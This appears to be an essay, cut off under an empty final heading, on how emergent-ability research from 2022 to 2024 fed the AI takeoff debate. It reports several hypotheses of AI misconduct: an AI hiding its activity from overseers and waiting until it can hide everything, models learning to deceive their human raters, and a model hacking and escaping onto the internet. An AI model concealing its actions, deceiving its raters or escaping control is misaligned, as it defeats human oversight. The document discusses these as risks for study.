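# How emergent-ability findings were used on both sides of the AI takeoff debate, 2022–2024

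## What was the takeoff debate, and why did emergent abilities seem to bear on it?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The takeoff debate is about how fast and how smoothly this will happen. If powerful AI follows a long series of slightly weaker systems, researchers and governments can learn from each one. A large jump could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has thought to test for them.

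In 2021 nobody had observed a takeoff, so both sides argued from analogies and from the behaviour of existing systems. Language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of text, soon gave them something more definite to argue about. In 2022 several research groups reported that such models gain some abilities abruptly as developers make them larger, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford answered that much of the abruptness came from how people scored the tests. People in the takeoff debate used both findings.

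### The two views at the end of 2021

The takeoff debate predates language models. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected a gradual takeoff, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last. A decade later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a new case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone works out how to build the very powerful one.

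Yudkowsky replied to that essay almost line by line on 14 September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, posted the exchange on 22 November (MIRI, 2021). In a second discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how large a jump the company DeepMind had made with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a leading professional in 2016.

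Christiano held the continuity view, that slightly weaker AI will precede powerful AI at every step. His main reason was economic. When a technology is worth a lot of money, people build a crude version as soon as it is profitable, and competitors then use up the cheap improvements. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argued that progress leapt with AlphaGo because the best work had passed from single programmers to a large laboratory, and that an industry that had already spent trillions would have no such leap left. He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. If a system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so the first doubling of its impact would take about a year, and later doublings six months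 and then three.

Yudkowsky held the discontinuity view, that powerful AI may arrive in a large jump over what came before. He granted that precursors always exist but denied that they are very informative. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies away if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 further fissions, but grows without limit if the average is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence had this kind of threshold, which a developer would cross by finding a common core of reasoning that works across a vast range of subjects. He added that circumstances have thresholds too. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait, but would have reason to act once it could hide everything.

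The case for a sudden jump relied heavily on the chimpanzee example. Christiano argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, so usefulness could shoot up as a side effect of something else. Engineers aim at usefulness from the start, and what people aim at tends to improve steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance and said that evolution's path at least proves that a modest change in design can produce a huge change in breadth of ability. He is right, but a single case shows only that such a jump is possible. Christiano's answer removes a reason to expect the jump, but it isn't evidence that progress will be smooth. That evidence has to come from the history of other technologies or from AI itself.

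Neither man was certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. They also struggled to find a near-term event they disagreed about enough to bet on. The best candidate was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent to an AI performing at gold-medal level by the end of 2025, and Christiano, after some revision, about 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Taken at face value, the two forecasts imply that this result favours Yudkowsky's outlook by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence for a theory of takeoff.

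### Two ways to measure a takeoff

Christiano's essay defines a slow takeoff with a test that outsiders could in principle apply. World output must double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 per cent annual growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. If output rises from 100 to 200 between 2036 and 2040, and from 200 to 400 during 2042, the takeoff is slow. If it rises only from 100 to 115 between 2036 and 2040 and then doubles in a single year, the takeoff is fast.

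"Slow" is a misleading word for growth at six times the usual rate, and Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's answer to the test was a flat no. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent until the day an AI killed everyone, partly because regulators would keep weaker systems from transforming medicine, housing or transport. His answer shows a limit of the test. It measures AI's effect on the economy, which adoption delays and legal obstacles can hold back, so it can miss a sudden change in what AI is able to do.

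The words "slow" and "fast" also conflate speed with smoothness. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes people in the debate shifting to the terms "continuous" and "discontinuous" progress instead. Progress can be continuous and still fast, which *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates with the face of Mount Everest, continuous at every point but very steep. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model the essay discusses, predicted a takeoff that is gradual in Christiano's sense but still very quick. He expected about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

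Smoothness has a separate measure. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the forecasting group AI Impacts published in 2015 and updated until 2020, defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years by which progress arrived early. In the group's example, a quantity growing by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years had passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classed discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large.

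The researchers applied this to 38 historical trends. Twenty contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and twelve contained a large one that also stood clearly apart from the earlier trend. The researchers had sought out trends likely to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. The results also depend heavily on what is measured and what shape the earlier trend is assumed to have. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy released per unit of weight, but no clear gain in energy per unit of cost. The tonnage of Royal Navy battleships shows eleven moderate discontinuities against a linear or exponential trend, and none against a hyperbolic one.

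In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), AI Impacts found no convincing argument that a large jump in AI was more likely than the very low base rate for all technologies, but it regarded the question as open. The group found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018. It also found none that large for AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the boom in neural networks, though it had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

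### Loss, scaling laws and scaling curves

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. In the text "27 + 45 = 72", suppose for simplicity that "72" is a single token. After reading "27 + 45 =", a small model might give "72" a probability of 1 per cent, a medium-sized model 10 per cent and a large model 80 per cent. Each model's penalty for this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 4.6 for the small model, 2.3 for the medium one and 0.2 for the large one. A model's loss, or cross-entropy, is its average penalty per token over a long stretch of text.

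Loss falls with striking regularity as developers increase scale, which may mean the computation they spend on training (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), the number of adjustable parameters in the model, or the amount of training text. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. With b at 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute removes about 11 per cent of the reducible loss. Having fitted the curve on cheap models, a developer can forecast the loss of an expensive one before training it.

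People who use a model care about how well it performs tasks, which they measure with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a thousand two-digit sums. A scaling curve plots the score on such a task against model scale. Suppose each of the three models answers with the token to which it assigns the highest probability. The medium model gives "72" ten times the probability that the small model does, but it still gets the sum wrong if it gives "62" a slightly higher probability than "72". Across the benchmark, the small and medium models could both score close to zero and the large one close to 100 per cent. The scaling curve for addition would then be flat before rising almost vertically, even though the loss fell at every step.

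### Three meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" has a history in physics. According to *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, Philip Anderson argued in his August 1972 essay "More is different" that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", so nobody can infer chemistry from physics even though chemistry obeys physical law.

Writers on AI have used "emergent" in at least three ways. Some mean that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability. A model trained only to predict the next token may turn out to translate French, and that ability counts as emergent even if it improved gradually. Others mean that a larger model does a kind of thing smaller models do not do at all, which is closer to Anderson's idea. Here too, the ability may appear suddenly or gradually, since a new kind of behaviour can be weak at first.

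In the takeoff debate, an "emergent" ability is one that appears sharply and unpredictably as scale increases. Jason Wei and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2022, describing an ability that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties. Water, for example, boils sharply but at a predictable temperature. An ability that appears over a narrow range of scale is much less of a threat if developers know the range beforehand.

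### From single abilities to AI as a whole

Readers of the 2021 discussions saw the connection before the main papers appeared. In the comments on a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the forecaster Matthew Barnett posted a graph of language models' perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, on a standard collection of text called Penn Treebank. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, was perhaps one or two years ahead of the trend, and Barnett did not find this very shocking. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its perplexity. He said people had been surprised by what the model could do, such as picking up a task from a few examples, and challenged Barnett to find anyone who had said in 2018 at what size models would begin to do this.

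Barnett conceded that he knew of no such forecast, but said that people rarely make forecasts that specific, so the lack of one did not refute anyone. He expected most task scores to track perplexity fairly closely, though he allowed that arithmetic might be an exception. Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He wrote that the underlying trends might well stay smooth right up to the end of the world, but that they would be of no use to anyone who did not know at what point on them the dangerous abilities would appear.

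Another commenter, RomanS, cited early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Average scores had risen slowly as models grew from ten million to ten billion parameters, and much faster after that. On some tasks, performance went from nearly nothing to nearly human. He suggested that a runaway takeoff could begin the same way, when somebody doubles the size of a mostly useless model. Someone replied that contributors had probably submitted tasks that defeated small models but that large ones could just manage, and that average scores on such tasks would start rising faster at about that size whatever the models were like. They also noted that on the benchmarks in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-3, only arithmetic showed any real acceleration.

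One participant expected at least two clear cases in 2022, and a hundred by 2030, in which a hundredfold increase in model size brought a nonlinear gain in ability. On this account, the takeoff itself would look like one especially large case that sets off others. Yet the same participant guessed that this picture was closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's, so even people who expected abrupt gains did not agree on which side those gains supported.

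Emergent abilities seemed to bear on the takeoff debate because the abrupt appearance of single abilities as models grow might be evidence that AI as a whole will advance abruptly. Christiano's argument relies on slightly weaker systems being slightly less capable, and an abrupt scaling curve looks like a counterexample. But a scaling curve plots ability against model scale, whereas AI Impacts measured jumps in years and Christiano's test concerns the output of the world economy. Anyone who argues from the curve to the takeoff has to show how these measures are connected.

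### Timeline, 2021–2024

- **September–November 2021:** Yudkowsky and Christiano debate takeoff speeds, and MIRI publishes the transcript.
- **January 2022:** Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, begins a series of essays that applies Anderson's idea to AI.
- **February 2022:** Researchers at Anthropic describe large models as predictable in their loss and surprising in their abilities.
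- **June 2022:** The BIG-bench collaboration publishes its full results, and Wei and colleagues publish their survey of emergent abilities.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 and reports that it forecast the model's loss, and its score on some programming problems, from much smaller models.
- **April 2023:** Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo publish the metric critique, which wins an award at the NeurIPS conference in December.
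- **June 2024:** Schaeffer and a larger group publish an analysis of why scores on multiple-choice benchmarks remain hard to predict from scale.

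## What did the 2022 studies report, and what did their authors claim?

Scaling laws let developers forecast a language model's loss before they trained it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out that no such law covered what the model would be able to do. They called this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical, and thought it was risky because predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment, so companies build more models, while unpredictable abilities make it harder to anticipate what those models will do once people use them.

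### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

Loss can fall smoothly as models grow even when specific abilities appear abruptly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write. Ganguli and colleagues compared specific abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Suppose that each of a hundred tasks goes straight from no marks to full marks, each at a different model size. The average score then climbs one point at a time, which looks smooth on a graph. This averaging doesn't explain why any single ability appears abruptly, and Ganguli and colleagues said it was unclear when or why this happens.

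"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" took three examples from earlier papers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model managed 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 per cent. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 per cent. In a set of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 per cent at 68 billion parameters to 13 per cent at 138 billion, after barely rising over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

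The sizes of the models make these jumps hard to interpret. The list of models compiled later that year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) has no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a gap of about forty times. GPT-3 has a similar gap between 13 billion and 175 billion. A leap at one size and a steady climb across the gap would produce the same two scores. The programming models are only a factor of two apart in size, but the gain there is seven percentage points. The examples therefore show large gains that the smaller models gave little sign of, but they don't show how narrow a range of sizes those gains occurred over.

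Ganguli and colleagues also described how an ability that improves smoothly with scale can still surprise developers. People can put any request to a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. As an example, they gave language models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. They opposed this use of language models and chose the example because its harm was obvious. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. That ratio rose smoothly with model size from about 12 billion parameters, so a developer who had thought to run the test could have extrapolated it.

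### A score for breakthroughs

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, covered a much wider range of tasks. Researchers at Google asked other researchers to contribute hard and varied problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the project involved 450 researchers and 204 tasks. On most tasks, scores rose smoothly with model size. On about 5 per cent, according to Quanta's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), scores jumped at some threshold, and the researchers called these jumps "breakthroughs". The tasks with breakthroughs included unscrambling the letters of a word, reading the International Phonetic Alphabet and finding an English equivalent for a Swahili proverb. The threshold varied with the task and the model.

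The organisers were especially interested in abilities that appear suddenly, so the share might be different in a random sample of the tasks people give language models.

BIG-bench had one measure for steady improvement, which its authors called linearity, and another for jumps, which they called breakthroughness. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give the formula for jumps under the name "emergence score". If y₁, y₂ and so on are the scores of successively larger models, then

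score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The emergence score is the range of the models' results divided by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. It is positive when the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result does. If four models score 0, 30, 60 and 90 per cent, the range is 90 and the typical step is 30, so the emergence score is 3. If they score 1, 1.5, 2 and 90 per cent, the range is 89 and the typical step is 0.5, so the score is 178.

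The formula uses the models' sizes only to put them in order. A family whose two largest models differ fortyfold in size can therefore score high even if performance improved gradually between those sizes. The score also depends on the number of models, because ten equal steps give 10 and three give 3. It is useful for finding curves to examine more closely, and Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value as only suggesting emergence.

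The BIG-bench researchers themselves warned about brittle metrics, which give no credit to an answer with a small error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the abrupt leaps in BIG-bench disappeared when the researchers used smoother measures that allowed partial credit. The format of a question can also affect how abruptly accuracy rises with model size. One task showed a row of emojis and asked which film they stood for. A small model wrote a looping, meaningless sentence about a man, a medium-sized one guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the largest correctly named *Finding Nemo*. Quanta Magazine reports that accuracy improved more gradually with size when the researchers offered a choice of answers instead. Picking a film from a list is easier than naming one unaided, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of scoring.

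### Collecting emergent abilities

In June 2022, Wei and fifteen colleagues from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina called these jumps "emergent abilities", the term others then adopted. They defined an emergent ability as one that only larger models have, and wrote that performance stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above it. They compared this to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

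"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a survey that plots results published by other groups against training compute. Most of the tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples before the question and the model gets no further training. The survey also counted techniques as emergent if they failed to help small models but helped large ones. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

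For each ability, the authors listed the scale at which it emerged. A selection shows how widely these scales vary.

| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
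| Chain of thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest compute figure is about 28,000 times the smallest, so language models did not become capable at a single scale. The figures cover only models that somebody had built and tested, so the true threshold for five-digit addition in GPT-3 could lie anywhere between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Thresholds could also differ between model families. On the BIG-bench arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and Google's LaMDA at about 10²³, roughly five times as much.

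Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, since GPT-3 reads text in one direction and learns by predicting the next token. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, was still at chance.

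This is the best single case in the survey for unpredictability, because experts had drawn the wrong conclusion from a flat curve. The comparison within PaLM is also fairly clean, since both versions were trained on 780 billion tokens. But it is only one case, and the developers had offered their explanation as a possibility. Most abilities could still be predictable even if some successes are not.

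### How common were the jumps?

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, abrupt jumps affected a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare". They called this evidence anecdotal and asked for a systematic study, which Wei and colleagues partly provided. Two of them sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand into tasks that improved smoothly, tasks that emerged, and tasks on which every model stayed near chance. Another 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions to give a stable score. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as "near-random" is a matter of judgement and published their labels so that others could check them.

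They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Analogical reasoning and emotional understanding had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. These findings were little help in predicting which dangerous ability would appear next.

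Wei later published a longer list on his website, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which includes 67 tasks from BIG-bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, seven tasks from other papers and twelve prompting or training techniques. The 67 tasks are about 32 per cent of BIG-bench's 210, far above the 5 per cent that Quanta Magazine reported. Part of the difference comes from PaLM, since 42 of the 67 tasks first emerged in one of its versions. Without those, 25 tasks remain, or about 12 per cent, which is still more than double Quanta's figure.

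The labels for individual tasks also varied. Berti and colleagues mention that a periodic table task scored high for breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues had put it among the tasks that improve smoothly. It is reasonable to conclude that performance appeared to improve abruptly on between a twentieth and a third of BIG-bench tasks, depending on the models and the criterion.

The total of 137 also overstates the number of separate discoveries, because it counts each subject of the MMLU exam individually. Forty-four of the entries, almost a third, are MMLU subjects that emerged with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The next smaller Chinchilla in the survey had 7 billion parameters and about one sixty-sixth of the training compute, so a single improvement in general knowledge between these two models was counted 44 times.

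### Accuracy, loss and partial credit

In the survey's appendix, Wei and colleagues tested whether small models were really making no progress. They took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed to gain an ability abruptly. Three required a written answer and three were multiple-choice. For each task, they compared the usual score with the model's loss on the correct answers.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" stated in advance that if loss fell while accuracy was near chance, small models were improving in a way that accuracy failed to capture, and that if loss stayed flat, they weren't improving. Loss fell on all six tasks. The paper concluded that the usual scores can mask steady gains, which agreed with the BIG-bench collaboration's finding from the same set-up.

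On the three written tasks, the loss curve also had an "elbow", a point where the pace of improvement changed, at the scale where accuracy began to rise. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the authors compared the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. These moved together until the scale where accuracy rose, then separated. The authors attributed the early movement to larger models giving fewer probabilities very close to zero. Some of the early fall in loss may therefore have come from less extreme guesses rather than a growing ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This makes falling loss good evidence that the model was changing, but weaker evidence that it was gaining the ability being tested.

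"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" cautioned that exact string match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is identical to the correct one, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". For example, a model may get more and more digits of a sum right but still score zero until it gets them all. The paper described this as at best a partial explanation, since abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. It also rescored three tasks with written answers, using measures that give partial credit for overlapping words or similar meaning, and the jumps remained.

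That seems to conflict with Berti and colleagues' account of BIG-bench, in which smoother measures removed the jumps. Both results can be true if they concern different tasks or scoring methods, and three tasks are too few to settle the matter. Schaeffer and colleagues later reanalysed some of these data and attributed the jumps mainly to the choice of metric. The 2022 authors had already named the metric as a possible cause, and they disagreed with the later critique mainly about how much it could explain.

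Wei and colleagues wrote that their analysis of the smooth loss curves neither explained why accuracy rose when it did nor offered a way to predict the scale at which it would rise. A developer who saw loss falling on an arithmetic task would know that the model was changing, but not how much more it had to be scaled up before it could add.

### Thresholds that moved

Wei and colleagues argued that better data, a different architecture or improved training could bring an ability to a smaller model, so they did not treat the scales in the table, such as 10²³ FLOP for chain-of-thought reasoning, as fixed requirements. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 performed near chance. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with less compute than either, did better than chance on the same tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's training text,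 which contained more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's, might be responsible, along with differences in design, but they had no experiment that separated these causes.

Following instructions is a clearer case because the threshold in model size fell soon after its discovery. One group found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, taught models to follow written instructions only if they had at least 68 billion parameters. It made models with 8 billion or fewer perform worse. Another group then got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on human ratings of its answers, and people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models.

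Falling thresholds weaken any forecast that relies on model size alone. A curve drawn in 2022 could show roughly how much compute an ability needed with the methods of the time, but later methods might need far less. For someone worried about dangerous abilities, this is a second source of surprise, because an ability that seemed to require an enormous model could appear in a much smaller one.

### What the authors expected of larger models

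In the survey, Wei and colleagues asked whether more scaling would give models new abilities, and named the dozens of BIG-bench tasks that every model still failed as the most likely candidates. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an article by Wei and Bommasani for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also listed this as an open question.

Other versions were more confident. Google's website lists the survey as Zoph, Raffel and colleagues (2022), *Emergent abilities of large language models*, and the abstract there reads that emergence "suggests" more scaling could expand what models can do. On his own site, Wei wrote that emergent abilities mean further scaling would unlock more of them, and called the idea "super exciting". Past examples make that likely for some tasks, but they can't show which ones or how many. According to the survey, scaling might reach hardware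 limits before some abilities appear, others may never appear, and an ability could emerge and then level off below a useful standard.

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that dangerous abilities might be absent from small models and hard to anticipate in large ones, and that understanding abrupt jumps might be especially important for AI safety. Wei and colleagues wrote that some risks might appear only in future models, possibly including inadvertent deception and the writing of harmful content. They added that such risks matter whether or not they meet the definition of emergence.

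Ganguli's and Wei's groups presented evidence and warnings about particular abilities. Neither group claimed that AI as a whole would advance suddenly or took a position on takeoff. Other writers extended the argument to the arrival of powerful AI.

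## How were the 2022 findings used to argue for sudden jumps?

Writers on AI risk drew three conclusions from the abrupt gains that researchers had found in language models. The most modest was that some abilities of future models will surprise the people who build them. A stronger one was that dangerous abilities, such as deception or hacking, may appear without warning. The strongest was that general intelligence may arrive in a jump (the discontinuity view). Writers who relied on scaling curves mostly drew the first two conclusions. The best-known defenders of the discontinuity view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued mainly from human evolution and made little use of the curves.

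Much of this reasoning also predates the papers of 2022. It began with GPT-3, and the later surveys mainly supplied more examples.

### Trends that break

Steinhardt's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, published in October 2021, responded to a report on foundation models, the large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. He used emergence to mean a qualitative change that results from increasing some quantity, as in Anderson's essay. Such changes often happen quickly once the quantity passes a threshold, as when ice melts. One of his examples was GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, which appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size.

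Steinhardt concluded that new behaviours would keep emerging and that some would do so suddenly. If models became good at hacking, people could misuse them before anyone had time to respond. He also expected deception, because developers increasingly train models on human ratings of their answers, and a model that misleads its raters can earn better ratings. Misleading people also becomes easier as a model gets better at planning and learns more about its surroundings. Steinhardt offered no scaling curve for deception. The incentive explains why deception might appear, and the arithmetic example only suggests that it might appear quickly.

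Steinhardt estimated that a new ability takes six months to five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. A regulator could be too slow even if the ability improved in small steps over the full five years, so his warning is compatible with the continuity view.

Steinhardt turned this into an argument about forecasting in the essays he began in January 2022. Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by measuring trends and extending them. He gave four cases in which growth in some quantity changed the field in ways such forecasts would have missed.

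| What grew | What changed | Steinhardt's date |
|---|---|---|
| Data storage | Learning from data became a practical way to build AI | about 1995 |
| Computing power and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods | about 2015 |
| Model size and training text | Models picked up tasks from a few examples in the prompt | 2020 |
| Training time | Small networks suddenly generalised long after memorising their examples | 2021 |

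The storage example shows how broadly he meant this. A scientist had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars, and the 2.87 million sentences that IBM used would have been hard to handle earlier. The 2020 example is narrower. On one translation task, GPT-3's score on BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones, rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters.

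The last case is grokking. Researchers trained small networks on artificial problems in logic and mathematics. After 1,000 training steps, the networks got every training example right but almost no new ones. Their accuracy on new examples began to rise sharply at around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

The gaps between the four dates are twenty years, five years and one year. Steinhardt argued that breaks in trends follow an accelerating trend of their own, so anyone who extrapolates consistently should expect other extrapolations to fail more and more often. He called pure trend extrapolation "self-defeating" as a way of predicting AI.

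Four cases are too few to establish an accelerating trend, and recent cases are easier to remember than old ones. Steinhardt acknowledged both problems and offered to bet on further breaks. Cheap storage changed the habits of a whole research field over many years, whereas grokking happens inside one small network during a single training run. Steinhardt reserved the term "phase transition" for sharp changes but then applied it to all four cases, including the slow change brought by cheap storage. Since a trend can break because progress slows down or because it speeds up, his argument is a good reason to be less confident in any forecast of AI, including a forecast of a sudden jump.

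Steinhardt also gave examples from other sciences, which moved his opinion about as much as the four cases did. A few ants wander and starve, but a large number form a self-sustaining colony. A quantum computer with 50 qubits is a curiosity, while one with 20 million could break the world's encryption. He thought biology was the closest parallel to machine learning, since in both fields an optimisation process builds complicated objects out of simple parts.

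He was still optimistic that researchers would find regularities that survive repeated phase transitions, because they can run controlled experiments on neural networks far more easily than on economies. When a commenter objected that he had shown only that prediction is hard, he replied that he wanted forecasters to give abstract argument about half the weight, rather than the field's default of about 5 per cent.

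### What a loss curve leaves out

In a 2021 exchange about GPT-3's place on the trend, Gwern replied to Matthew Barnett with an argument that people in the takeoff debate kept quoting. He wrote an imaginary interview with someone who forecasts AI by extending the curve for loss. The interviewer asks at what loss a language model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster doesn't know, but can say what happens if the line continues. The forecaster also can't say which ability will emerge next, at what size models will start learning from examples, or how much money a further small fall in loss would be worth.

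*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses made-up numbers to restate the point that perplexity can improve gradually while everything people care about changes suddenly. In its example, a model's perplexity starts at 100 and falls by one point a year. At 80 the model is useless, and a year later, at 79, it is strong enough to take over the world.

Gwern thought the smooth overall curve was probably the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped curves, each with its own plateau and breakthrough. Ganguli and colleagues gave much the same account a few months later.

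Yudkowsky used Gwern's argument to challenge Christiano. He called the gradualist case a kind of shell game, in which people point to a smooth underlying trend and then promise that the abilities built on it will also improve smoothly. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano found this "totally bogus". He was happy to make gradualist forecasts of revenue, jobs done by AI or any existing benchmark, and said that if those were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose better ones. Barnett pointed to Google's research on a chatbot, in which human ratings of the replies' sensibleness and specificity rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. He also asked Yudkowsky to name an ability that would jump, define it exactly and bet on it.

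Gwern was right that nobody can tell what a model can do from its loss curve alone. For dangerous abilities, this is a reason to worry, because a developer who doesn't know at what loss a model will learn to hack can't promise that the next model won't. But the argument shows only that the location of the threshold is unknown, and an ability can improve gradually from an unknown starting point. The argument also doesn't address Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress, which was competition between developers.

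Another participant in the thread gave an example that fits both views. He expected that at some point between 2020 and 2050, AI would become able to find serious security flaws in the software of 2020. In retrospect this would look like someone flicking a switch, although the models' performance on toy problems would probably have risen smoothly beforehand.

### A sceptic reads the survey

Aidan O'Gara, who doubted the discontinuity view, made the plainest use of Wei and colleagues' survey in the takeoff debate. In August 2022 he shared the paper on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as aog. He had previously argued that because intelligence is not one coherent thing, AI would not suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence and set off a "hard", or very fast, takeoff. He wrote that the paper did not entirely resolve that debate but was "strong evidence that language models often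 have surprising jumps in capabilities".

O'Gara drew a narrow conclusion from the paper and kept it separate from the question of general intelligence. The word "often" overstates how frequent the jumps were, since they occurred on a minority of BIG-bench tasks. The jumps also fit his earlier opinion quite well, because intelligence could still be a bundle of separate skills if a model learns to unscramble words at one scale and to match Swahili proverbs at another.

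### A loosely used word

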